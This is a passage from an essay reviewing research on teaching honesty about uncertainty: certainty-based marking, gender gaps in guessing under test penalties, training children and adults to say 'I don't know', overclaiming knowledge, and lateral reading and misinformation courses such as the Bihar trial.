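The three imaginary students who each got six out of ten right would get very different marks under this scheme. Carla would choose level 3 for her right answers, which she was sure of, and level 1 for her wrong ones, which she doubted, and get 18 marks. Ben, who was 60% sure of everything, would choose level 1 throughout and get 6. Ana was 80% sure of everything, which is on the border between levels 2 and 3. She would get 4 marks if she always chose level 2 and −6 if she always chose level 3.

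Whether such marking encourages honesty depends heavily on the exact penalties. Gardner-Medwin describes a similar scheme, wrongly attributed to UCL by another writer, with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 marks. Under that scheme, anyone who is more than 50% sure does best to claim the highest certainty, and anyone less sure should leave the question blank. Students who honestly chose the lower levels would lose out to those who were brash or had worked out this strategy.

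*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reports results from 17 medical exams that counted towards students' grades. Each had 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students, who had already practised certainty-based marking with detailed feedback. To see how consistently the marks measured ability, Gardner-Medwin split each exam into odd and even questions and checked how well scores on one half predicted scores on the other.

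| Score on one half → score on the other half | Correlation, whole class | Correlation, bottom third |
|---|---|---|
| Number right → number right | 0.814 | 0.428 |
| Certainty-based → number right | 0.829 | 0.460 |
| Certainty-based → certainty-based | 0.859 | 0.560 |

The last row shows the largest gain but is the hardest to interpret. A student who is timid on the odd questions will probably be timid on the even ones too, so certainty-based scores could be more consistent without measuring knowledge better. The middle row avoids this problem because it uses each score to predict the number of right answers on the other half. Certainty-based scores predicted this slightly better than the number of right answers did, which is good evidence that the ratings contain information about what students know.

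*Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013), a later analysis of 17 UCL exams, used a bonus that comes closer to measuring discrimination. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide to the scheme on a widely used teaching platform, gives an example. A student who gets 80% of answers right and gives every answer the same certainty level, choosing the most suitable one, will average 1.2 marks. A student with the same accuracy who averages 1.5 must have sorted good answers from bad to some extent, and receives a bonus of 3 percentage points. The bonuses in the UCL exams were typically 2 to 5 points. Students who took online self-tests while still learning the material often got negative bonuses because they were confident about things that were false.

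The students were also fairly well calibrated. At each level, most students' share of right answers fell within the range where that level scores best. Gardner-Medwin calculated how much each student would have gained by using the most suitable levels, and added the difference to the score so that nobody could blame a fail on poor calibration. The adjustment exceeded 2% on 18% of papers because of underconfidence, and on only 3% because of overconfidence.

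The correlations in the table use scores that Gardner-Medwin had already adjusted to remove some of the effects of misjudged certainty. Students who know that examiners will make such adjustments have less reason to choose their certainty levels carefully. Because all the students had practised, we can't tell from the exams how much of their good calibration came from the practice, the feedback or the penalties.

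### A comparison in Tehran

Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, scored the same answers with both ordinary and certainty-based marking. Second-year medical students in Tehran sat ten epidemiology exams and rated their certainty in each answer. The 935 students analysed averaged 13.1 out of 20 with ordinary marking and 12.3 with certainty-based marking. Switching to certainty-based marking changed 85 of the 794 passes to fails and 34 of the 141 fails to passes.

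Rashidi and colleagues suggest that students who passed only under certainty-based marking may have been better qualified, and that those who failed only under it may have relied on guesswork. They acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the students' competence, so they couldn't check this. The overall fall in scores may also have little to do with guessing. At UCL, students who get 80% of answers right typically receive only half of the available certainty-based marks, so a fixed pass mark can be harder to reach. Rashidi and colleagues conclude that certainty-based marking produced higher average scores and pass rates, which contradicts their own results.

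The exams didn't count towards students' progress, and the marks were different from UCL's. Rashidi and colleagues thought that penalties as heavy as −6 would discourage students from claiming high certainty. But if UCL students lost 3 marks instead of 6 for a level 3 mistake, they would do best to claim level 3 whenever they were more than 60% sure, and level 2 would never be the best choice. Students may not welcome even light penalties, since 67% of respondents to the Tehran survey wanted no penalty for mistakes made with high certainty.

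### Do penalties measure knowledge or boldness?

A proper scoring rule works only for people who want the highest average score. Many students have other aims, such as avoiding a fail. Suppose a student at UCL is 85% sure of an answer. Level 3 averages 1.65 marks and level 2 averages 1.4, but level 3 also carries a 15% chance of losing 6 marks. A cautious student might reasonably give up an average of a quarter of a mark to avoid that risk. The examiner would then see a lower certainty level than the student's belief warranted.

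Ordinary penalties for wrong answers can put people who are less willing to guess at a disadvantage. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) tested 406 people in the Boston area on practice questions from SAT history tests. When wrong answers carried no penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew just as much and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions also scored lower than others with the same knowledge.

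*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) found a similar pattern in 9,906 tests from a mathematics contest for schoolchildren in Madrid. Each question had five options, and a right answer earned 5 points. For the first 13 questions, wrong answers and blanks both earned nothing. For the last 12, a blank earned 1 point, the average score for a blind guess.

Girls skipped more questions than boys even in the first part, where skipping could only hurt them. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations there and grew by 0.14 in the second part. The reward for blanks lowered girls by about 10 places in a ranking of roughly 1,000. The reward had the largest effect on strong students, which makes sense because they would be more likely to answer the skipped questions correctly.

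Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute most of the gap in skipping to risk aversion. But they measured risk aversion by asking students how sure they had been before answering when a blank was worth a point. That is very close to asking whether they skipped questions, so the answers unsurprisingly explain the skipping.

Studies disagree more about whether penalties lower women's scores relative to men's. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) reports that when Chile's university entrance exam dropped its penalty, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did the gap in scores, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that in Turkey's entrance exam, women skipped more questions than men only in quantitative tracks.

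By contrast, Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, found that penalties for wrong answers did not harm women in an economics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. They randomly varied which questions carried penalties. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Women in this course were more likely to be high-ability students, who did relatively well under penalties, so the result may not apply where men and women know the material equally well.

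Certainty-based marking avoids part of the problem, because a cautious student can choose level 1 and still earn a mark. Gardner-Medwin compared 190 women with 141 men at UCL and found no significant gender differences in how often they were right at each certainty level, either in coursework or in exams. He also found no differences between ethnic groups in how certainty-based scores related to the share of right answers. He acknowledges that there might be differences when people first use the scheme.

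This is a good answer to the worry about gender, at least for practised students, but boldness can still vary among women and among men even if the two groups are equally bold on average. The 18% of papers with noticeable underconfidence suggest that some students were still too cautious. Gardner-Medwin argues that underconfidence is a real weakness, especially in future doctors, and that feedback should help students correct it. That seems a good reason to include certainty in their training, but a weaker reason to let it decide who passes a physiology exam.

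Letting people express doubt may sometimes help those disadvantaged by a forced choice. *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Harrison, Ross and Swarthout in which some participants could spread 80 tokens over eight possible answers to a puzzle. Putting all the tokens on the right answer earned two dollars, while spreading them out guaranteed a smaller payment. Women scored lower than men on the traditional version of the test, but higher on the version with tokens.

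### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

Until 2016, the SAT corrected for guessing by taking off a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. When the College Board (2014), which runs the test, announced that it would count only right answers, it described this as simpler and more transparent, and encouraged students to answer every question. Education Week (2014) reported that the change was meant to make test-taking strategy matter less. Under the old rule, students who knew that an educated guess would raise their score on average had an advantage over equally knowledgeable students who took the penalty as a warning not to guess.

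The College Board also faced commercial pressure from the rival ACT, which had no penalty for wrong answers and had recently overtaken the SAT, with 1.8 million test-takers to 1.7 million in the class of 2013. According to The Wall Street Journal, the College Board did not expect the changes to affect individual students' scores, but said they were meant to make the test fairer.

Under the new rule, a blank earns no more than a wrong answer, so students do best by always guessing. This removes both the advantage of knowing when to guess and any reason to admit ignorance.

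### What happens when the marks are gone?

To find out whether certainty-based marking makes students more honest in general, researchers could teach one group with it and another with ordinary marking. Later, they could ask both groups how sure they are of their answers in a new subject, without letting the ratings affect their marks. Neither Gardner-Medwin's analyses nor the Tehran study included such a test.

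Rashidi and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019). Students who used certainty-based marking in practice tests liked their course more but did no better in the final exam. The exam result concerns how much they learned, not how honestly they would report their certainty.

The UCL data show that students' certainty ratings depend on the stakes. Students were significantly more cautious about claiming level 3 in end-of-year exams than in voluntary coursework, even though the marks for each level were the same. If they claim certainty more freely when a mistake loses them only practice marks, they may do so even more when there is no penalty.

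## Can people be taught directly to say "I don't know"?

A few minutes of explanation and practice can get people to say "I don't know" more often, but they may also start saying it in response to questions they could have answered. The best evidence comes from research on interviewing children, where training worked better when it also encouraged children to answer the questions they could. There is much less evidence for courses that aim to teach a broad virtue such as intellectual humility.

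### Child witnesses

Police officers and social workers who question children about possible abuse need the children to admit when they don't know something. Children aren't used to this, because the adults around them often test what they know with questions such as "What colour are Daddy's shoes?" and expect a reply.

The habit is so strong that children answer questions that make no sense. In *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) describe one of their experiments, in which children answered most of the nonsensical yes/no questions, such as "Is a box louder than a knee?" The children later judged 92% of these questions to be silly, which suggests they could often tell that a question had no sensible answer. They were much readier to say "I don't know" to "Where do circles live?", which doesn't offer an answer to choose.

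If children answer because they think they have to, telling them they don't have to should help. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, staged an event in a classroom and then asked 6- and 8-year-olds both answerable questions about it and questions they had no way of answering. Instructions before the interview led the 6-year-olds to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions, and they got just as many of the answerable questions right.

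*The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* (Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson, 2015) reports that all the children in that experiment were allowed to say "I don't know". Some were also told that the interviewer hadn't been at the event. This made no difference to the 8-year-olds, who may not have needed the reminder. In a second experiment, Waterman and Blades let children describe the event in their own words before the questions began. This also produced more correct "I don't know" answers to yes/no questions, and the younger children answered more of the answerable questions correctly, so social pressure is evidently only part of the problem.

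Brubacher and colleagues reviewed 15 experiments in which researchers told only some of the children that they could say "I don't know". Telling them this was rarely enough. It had no effect in two experiments with children aged 5 and under. In a third, children aged 6 to 10 said "I don't know" more often but were no more accurate.

Three experiments without practice did find strong benefits, but their explanations were much more thorough. In one, children aged 3 to 5 spent 20 minutes watching a fox puppet in situations where it should say "I don't know". In the other two, the interviewer told children that they should say "I don't know" if asked, for example, the grandmother's age, because the story they had just heard hadn't mentioned it. Practice also helped in four of the five articles that included it.

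These experiments can't show whether practice works better than explanation alone. Researchers who included practice mostly questioned children a week or more after a live event, while those who didn't often used a video or a story and questioned children the same day. Danby, Brubacher and colleagues (2015) made a fairer comparison in *The Effects of Practice on Children's Ability to Apply Ground Rules*. All 260 children, aged 5 to 9, heard three rules, and half also practised them. Practice made children better at using the "I don't know" rule. It didn't help with the other two rules, which were to say when they didn't understand a question and to correct the interviewer's mistakes.

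### When "I don't know" replaces right answers

Practice in saying "I don't know" can reduce correct answers as well as mistakes. Gee, Gregory and Pipe (1999), in *'What colour is your pet dinosaur?'*, interviewed 157 children aged 9 to 13 about a visit to a science centre. Half of them first practised on questions such as whether the interviewer's middle name was Barbara or Jane, and were praised for saying "I don't know". These children made fewer mistakes on misleading questions, but in the first of two studies they also gave fewer correct answers to ordinary ones.

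In their second study, Gee and colleagues changed the training to also encourage children to answer when they knew the answer. The children again made fewer mistakes on misleading questions, this time without any loss of correct answers. Brubacher and colleagues describe a pair of experiments with 7-year-olds that showed the same pattern of results. The children in the first studies seem to have learned that the interviewer wanted to hear "I don't know", which is a reasonable conclusion if every practice question is unanswerable.

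Younger, maltreated children may not benefit even from careful instructions. McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, showed videos to 301 maltreated children aged 4 to 7 and asked about details that were and weren't in them. In the larger of two studies, instructions to say "I don't know" reduced wrong answers about real details, but reduced right answers by a similar amount. McWilliams and colleagues took this to mean that the children were simply saying "I don't know" more often. Research on misinformation describes a similar problem, in which people become more suspicious of true and false claims alike.

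The instructions also made children less likely to correct the interviewer. If someone asks what colour the man's hat was and the man had no hat, "He didn't have a hat" is a much better answer than "I don't know". Neither adding an instruction to correct mistakes nor having children promise aloud to say "I don't know" solved the problem. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* reports that when interviewers asked suggestive questions, children who corrected them tended to be more accurate, while those who gave answers like "I don't know" tended to be less accurate.

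Adults have the same trouble with questions about things that never happened. Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, showed students a five-minute video of a burglary and asked them ten answerable questions and ten unanswerable ones, such as where the robbers said they were going afterwards. Everyone was allowed to answer "I don't know". Half of the 54 students first spent two to four minutes learning to check a few things before replying, including where their information came from and how certain they were of it. In a second study, some of 50 other students were warned that some questions might not have an answer, and the rest were told nothing extra.

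| Average number out of ten | Untrained / trained | Not warned / warned |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: said the detail wasn't there | 3.9 / 4.9 | 5.0 / 4.3 |
| Unanswerable: "I don't know" | 3.1 / 3.1 | 1.7 / 2.7 |
| Unanswerable: invented an answer | 3.0 / 2.0 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Answerable: right | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.3 / 4.8 |
| Answerable: "I don't know" | 2.1 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| Answerable: wrong | 3.3 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 2.5 |

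The trained students invented a third fewer answers. On the unanswerable questions, they more often said that the detail wasn't in the video, but didn't say "I don't know" more often. The differences on the answerable questions were not statistically significant. The warning mostly made people answer less often. Scoboria and colleagues conclude that the training had an effect that knowing about the trick questions could not produce.

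I would want to see that repeated with more people.

Students who got neither the training nor the warning followed the same procedure in both studies, but they rejected 3.9 unanswerable questions in one study and 5.0 in the other. That difference is slightly larger than the apparent effect of the training.

Results from real interviews are less encouraging than those from experiments. *An Examination of “Don't Know” Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues, 2014) studied transcripts of 76 interviews about alleged sexual abuse in England and Wales. In half of them, the interviewer told the child it was fine to say "I don't know", but no child practised saying it. The children who were told this said it no more often than the others.

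The interviewers also undermined the rule by rejecting nearly 30% of the children's "I don't know" answers, typically by asking about the same topic again with riskier questions. Children often then gave an answer they had just said they didn't have. A child who learns the rule at the start of an interview can quickly unlearn it if the interviewer keeps pressing.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

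Adults also claim knowledge they don't have when nobody is pressing them. To measure this, researchers ask people how familiar they are with each term on a list. Some of the terms are invented, so anyone who claims to know them is overclaiming. Researchers include real terms to distinguish people who can tell what they know from people who avoid overclaiming by denying that they know anything.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew financial terms, including invented ones such as "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who considered themselves good at biology overclaimed about biology in particular.

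Warning people that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the link between self-rated knowledge and overclaiming. This makes it less likely that the self-rated experts were bluffing, since the warning gave bluffers a good reason to stop. They may have sincerely felt that they recognised the terms. In another experiment, people who took an easy geography quiz came to think they knew more about geography, and then claimed to know more places that don't exist. So confidence in one's expertise seems to cause overclaiming.

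Real expertise has the opposite effect. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who saw themselves as experts were more likely to. Problems arise when people's confidence grows faster than their knowledge, which teaching can cause. According to *Learning More Than You Can Know*, introductory education leads people to overestimate how much they know. The art history lecture in Stone and Opel's experiment had a similar side effect.

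### Courses in intellectual virtue

Some educators would rather help students acquire intellectual virtues than teach them directly to say "I don't know". These virtues are lasting habits of good thinking, such as curiosity and intellectual humility, which is the readiness to recognise the limits of what one knows. A humble student should then say "I don't know" without needing a rule.

The University of California, Irvine, has tried this on a large scale. Its Anteater Virtues programme, named after the university's mascot, consists of online modules on curiosity, integrity, humility and tenacity. UCI Magazine's *In Pursuit of Scholarly Values* reports that every student hears about the virtues during orientation, and that more than 3,000 have chosen to continue since the programme began in 2019.

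Orona and Pritchard (2021), in *Inculcating curiosity*, assessed students before and after an early module. They reported on students' satisfaction and gains across several learning outcomes, but had no comparison group. Students might have improved over the same weeks without the module, or worked out from it which answers their teachers hoped to see. The university's magazine describes later results as promising and says participants develop stronger intellectual character, but students who volunteer for extra lessons on curiosity and tenacity were probably more curious and tenacious already.

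Questionnaires are a particular problem here. A typical item on intellectual humility asks people how far they agree that their beliefs might be wrong. A course that praises humility also teaches students to agree with that item, whether or not they become readier to admit ignorance. A modest person might rate themselves lower after the course because they noticed how often they bluff. A better test would be to assign students to the course at random and, some months later in an unrelated class, give them all a list of real and invented terms and ask which ones they know. Orona, Pritchard and colleagues note that few studies have examined whether education produces virtues like intellectual humility, and that even fewer were experiments.

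Philosophers disagree about whether the approach could work in principle. Jason Baehr argues that developing intellectual virtues should be a central aim of education. Kotzee, Carter and Siegel, in *Educating for Intellectual Virtue*, object that this gives students too little guidance on what to do. The usual method is to hold up admirable thinkers as examples, but a student who admires a humble scientist still has to work out whether the evidence justifies a conclusion. Kotzee and colleagues think schools should teach critical thinking instead, because it includes the know-how for such problems.

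Baehr (2023), in *Educating for Good Thinking*, replies to this objection by examining how far virtues and critical thinking overlap. In his account, each virtue involves a skill as well as a motive. An inquisitive person, for instance, wants to understand things and is good at asking questions. Teachers can have students practise the skill, so they can do more than encourage students to admire the virtue.

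If that is right, the two sides may disagree less about what should happen in a classroom than about what to call it. The interviewing research supports Kotzee and colleagues on the need for specific guidance, since children did better with worked examples and practice than when they were only told the rule. But the children needed more than skill, because many of those who answered nonsensical questions could tell that the questions were silly and lacked a reason to say so.

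### Does honesty carry over from one situation to another?

Teaching honesty as a virtue assumes that a person can be honest in general. The American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May challenged this assumption in three volumes published between 1928 and 1930. They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when the children thought no one was watching. In one test, pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. In another, they had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, a task so hard that a high score meant they had peeked.

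Pupils who cheated in one situation were only a little more likely to cheat in another, and the correlations between different kinds of test averaged a little over 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of separate habits tied to particular situations. They also found that moral instruction made little difference. Children who regularly attended Sunday school or belonged to organisations that taught good character cheated about as much as other children.

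Later researchers found more consistency in the same results. In *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963), the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the correlations and concluded that there was a modest general tendency towards honesty after all. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley argued in 1983 that single tests were the wrong place to look for it. Whether a child cheats on a given morning depends on many passing things, such as how hard the questions are and who is sitting nearby, and these partly cancel out over many tests. If any two tests correlate at 0.23, the average of nine tests should correlate with the average of nine others at

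9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73.

So both sides could be right about the numbers, because a long series of tests can predict a child's average behavior fairly well even if a single test is a poor predictor of what the child will do on the next.

More recent work also suggests that honesty is partly a stable trait. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of cheating and found that people who scored higher on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait measured by questionnaire, cheated less. This trait concerns sincerity, fairness and modesty, and is not the same as intellectual humility. The finding gives some support to questionnaires, but it comes from comparing people who already differed, so it doesn't show that a course which raises someone's score will also make them cheat less. The reanalyses of Hartshorne and May's data also gave no evidence that Sunday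 schools made children more honest.

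## Does teaching students to investigate sources make them better judges or only more suspicious?

Learning to investigate sources can make students better judges. In the largest trial, in the Indian state of Bihar, students who took a course of about four months were still better at telling true stories from false ones four months after it ended, even on a subject the course had avoided. Shorter lessons usually achieve much less, and some mainly make people doubt everything. Looking things up can strengthen a false belief when the search results are bad.

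### How fact-checkers read a website

Lateral reading is what professional fact-checkers do when they land on an unfamiliar website. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year Stanford University students as they evaluated live websites. Participants could look up anything they liked and described their thoughts aloud.

In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advised schools not to treat any group of students as especially likely to be bullied.

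One student judged the College almost entirely by the look of its page. She thought the name sounded legitimate, liked the bullet points and headings, and was glad there were no adverts. She decided the College was the more reliable of the two.

A fact-checker spent eight seconds on the same page and then searched for the College's name. On Wikipedia he read that it was a socially conservative group, and the entry linked to newspaper articles and critical reports about the College. When he went back to the College's article, he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as a likely reference to gay students, among others. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. He reached an accurate conclusion in less than two minutes.

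| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of conclusions about the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Quality of conclusions about the Academy (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left it | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Found out who was behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |

All ten fact-checkers correctly judged the Academy reliable and the College unreliable, while 15 of the 25 students thought the College was more reliable. Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the fact-checkers' success, because someone who distrusted every website would have been wrong about the Academy.

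The last row of the table comes from another task. The website minimumwage.com argues against raising the minimum wage and belongs to an institute that describes its research as nonpartisan. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both, but neither mentions the firm on its pages, so people could discover the connection only by looking elsewhere.

Many schools and university libraries give students checklists for judging websites, some with as many as 30 questions. They typically ask whether a page names its author, cites sources and gives contact details. Anyone can easily add these features, and an organisation that wants to hide its purpose has a strong reason to. The College's article had a doctor's name, a scientific-looking abstract and references to medical journals. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references, and several said these made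 them trust the site more. Wineburg and McGrew suspect that checklists could make students easier to fool, although they didn't test this.

The study is small, and fact-checkers differ from students in knowledge as well as in their use of browser tabs. They recognise many publications and know, for instance, that a non-profit isn't necessarily impartial. Students who copy the habit of opening a new tab may still not know how to judge the pages they find.

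### What students learn in class

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested the method in an American school district. They randomly chose three of six similar high schools for the lessons. Over three months, teachers there gave 271 students in government classes six lessons of about an hour each, while 228 students at the other schools took the usual course. Sawchuk (2020), in *A ‘Good News’ Story*, reported early results showing that the taught students gained about two and a half points on a 14-point test of evaluating online sources, while the others gained just over half a point.

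With only three schools in each group, one or two unusually good teachers could account for some of the difference. The researchers also designed both the lessons and the test, which tends to make effects look larger. Sawchuk also reports early signs of smaller gains among Black students and students who didn't speak English at home.

The lessons did try to teach students when to trust a source. In a sample lesson from Wineburg and colleagues, the teacher first shows the class the Against Malaria Foundation's plain website, which has a ".com" address and prominent requests for money, and then a health tweet by a physician with more than 280,000 followers. When students investigate, they learn that an organisation that rates charities considers the foundation highly cost-effective, and that US regulators have repeatedly warned the physician's company about illegal claims for its products.

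The test was less balanced than this lesson. Four of its six tasks used a source that deserved little trust, such as a photograph posted by a stranger or a climate website sponsored by fossil fuel companies. In the other two, students chose the better of two sources. Because students had to explain at least some of their answers, they couldn't get full marks by rejecting everything. But students who had merely become more suspicious would probably still have gained some points.

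A study of a college civics course in New York used a better mix of items. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), four instructors each taught at least one class with a lateral reading programme and one without it. The 136 students in the programme had six class sessions and three online assignments. The other 94 took the ordinary civics course.

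At the end, each student judged four items from the internet. Some were false or misleading, such as an article promoting baking soda as a cancer treatment. Others were true, including a news story about a school district that armed its students with rocks. To get full marks for an item, students had to both read laterally and settle on a suitable level of trust.

| Type of item | Full marks, taught | Full marks, not taught |
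|---|---|---|
| News story | 44% | 1% |
| Photograph | 29% | 1% |
| Science or medicine | 24% | 0% |
| Message from an interest group | 14% | 1% |

The scoring explains part of the contrast. An untaught student who rejected the baking soda treatment because it made no medical sense couldn't get full marks without also searching for outside information. The table is therefore good evidence that the taught students learned the method, but it doesn't show how much more accurate their judgments were than the other students'. The results also combine trustworthy and untrustworthy items, so we can't see whether students improved equally on both.

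Even after the course, 39% of the taught students didn't get full marks on any item. Before the course, students said they checked sources in these ways between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% did so successfully on any of the four items. From a questionnaire alone, most of them would have seemed to have the skill already.

Two studies without comparison groups show what can go wrong once students do look elsewhere. *Measuring what matters* describes the classes of one biology teacher, who taught five hour-long lessons over a school year. Students evaluated a climate website with funding from the fossil fuel industry. The share of the 109 responses that showed an attempt at lateral reading rose from 7% to 61%. But some students who learned that companies such as Exxon Mobil funded the site took this as a reason to trust it, which was the opposite of what their teacher intended.

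Breakstone, Smith and colleagues counted such mistakes in *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online nutrition course with four one-hour modules on evaluating sources. On a similar climate task, the number of students who looked beyond the site rose from 3 to 67 out of 87. But 31 of those 67 either decided the site was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons, so only 41% of the class looked beyond the site and questioned it for a good reason. It is encouraging that the students used the method on climate change after practising it on nutrition.

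Students apparently learn to open a new tab to look up a source faster than they learn to interpret what they find. To see why Exxon Mobil's money matters, a student has to know what the company sells and how climate policy might affect the company. Lessons on searching may not teach that.

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to evaluate sources. The average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But effects varied so much between programmes that Fendt and colleagues expect a new programme's effect to fall anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly one programme in seven makes people worse at judging sources.

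### The trial in Bihar

Bihar is India's poorest state. Only 19% of the students in this trial used the internet, and 11.5% had their own mobile phone. False beliefs about health were common. More than half of the students who didn't take the course believed that exorcism can cure snake bites.

For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) recruited about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, with the help of a state government agency. They randomly assigned about half of the villages to a course on misinformation. Students in the other villages took a course in conversational English, so that both groups spent time in class with a teacher and other students. Families signed up before the villages were assigned, and students learned which course they would take only at the first session.

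Each course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks. In the misinformation course, students learned about the harm that false health claims cause, the biases that make people accept them, and ways to judge sources. For example, they learned to notice emotional language and to ask whether a source had the right expertise for the topic, as a community health worker does for medical questions. They also practised talking to relatives who spread false claims, with one student playing the parent at a family dinner. Homework and printed summaries reinforced the sessions. Students attended about three sessions on average, and 53% attended all four.

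In the weeks after the course, interviewers asked students about eight health statements, four true and four false. Students in the villages with the misinformation course were better at telling true statements from false ones than students in the other villages, by 0.32 standard deviations. The result held when Amar and colleagues left out the two statements that teachers had discussed in class. This is a large effect by the standards Kraft proposes for education trials, though again the researchers wrote the test.

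Students in the course also became better at judging which sources to trust and which stories to share, with a gain of 0.21 on each measure. They relied less on unproven remedies for serious illnesses. They were no better than the other students at defining the biases they had studied, so they seem to have retained the habits better than the theory.

About four months after the course, interviewers phoned a random sample of 2,059 students and one parent or guardian of each. This time they also asked students about political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election. The course had avoided politics because the government was a partner in it. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

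| Four months after the course | Acceptance of true or reliable items | Rejection of false or unreliable items | Overall discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, health statements | −0.06 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| Students, political stories | −0.01 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Students, trust in sources | −0.07 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Parents, health statements | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.27 |

The political result is the most important one, because students couldn't have learned the answers in class. Parents, who hadn't taken the course, also improved. They may have read the handouts or talked to their children, and could have learned facts about health this way without becoming better judges of new claims.

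The gains came entirely from students rejecting more false items. None of the changes in the first column is statistically significant. Right after the course, students believed true health statements slightly less than before, but four months later the researchers could no longer detect this drop. Amar and colleagues consider a little extra scepticism a reasonable trade-off in a place where people tend to believe almost everything they hear and major news outlets sometimes broadcast false reports.

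The two courses had different teachers as well as different subjects. The misinformation teachers included journalists, professors and fact-checkers, whereas a local consultant recruited the English teachers separately, so some of the effect could come from better teaching. The students also judged the statements on the spot, with no opportunity to look anything up, so the trial didn't test whether they would investigate a source.

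### Why did the gains last in Bihar?

A recent trial in Germany was less successful. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. Some learned to investigate news outlets by lateral reading, others to check individual claims by searching online, and a control group learned neither. Both kinds of training brought small improvements in discernment, but some were not distinguishable from zero.

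Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer distinguishably better than the control group. But discernment had improved in every group, so the trained people hadn't necessarily forgotten what they learned. The control group may have improved because they had practiced with the test, or because the second set of questions was easier.

Length is one possible explanation for the difference between the two trials. The Bihar course took six hours of class time, while most of the media literacy lessons that Amar and colleagues list took minutes. A four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire raised discernment by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, and spending a few minutes reading tips raised it by 0.11 among Indians who took part online. But an hour of in-person training in India had no detectable effect. In Bihar, students seemed to need at least two sessions to show any gain, although those who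 kept attending were probably keener to begin with.

The setting may have mattered just as much. Villagers trusted the agency behind the course, students received a government certificate for finishing it, and lively teaching was rare in the area. Students in Bihar also had more room to improve. A good course can change many minds when half of a group thinks exorcism cures snake bites. German adults probably started with fewer beliefs of this kind, so even an excellent lesson might have raised their scores only slightly.

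Amar and colleagues also wanted to change norms, meaning what students and their friends considered acceptable to believe and pass on. The evidence that this happened is mixed. Students in the misinformation course said they were less likely to share misinformation from friends, but they were no more willing to correct a friend. The course had no overall effect on whether students volunteered as "truth ambassadors" or chose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine. Boys did become more willing to take such steps, but girls did not, perhaps because local customs discourage girls from confronting people in public.

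Of the three explanations, the length of the course seems the most promising to me, because it is the easiest for other schools to copy and fits most of the earlier results. But the trial can't confirm it, since every village with the misinformation course got the same number of sessions. Researchers could test it by giving some villages one session and others four.

Teaching people to judge claims has an advantage over correcting false stories one by one. *Debunking "Fake News" on Social Media* compared fact-checks with a brief media literacy lesson and found that the fact-checks affected only beliefs about the stories they corrected.

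### Telling better judgment from suspicion

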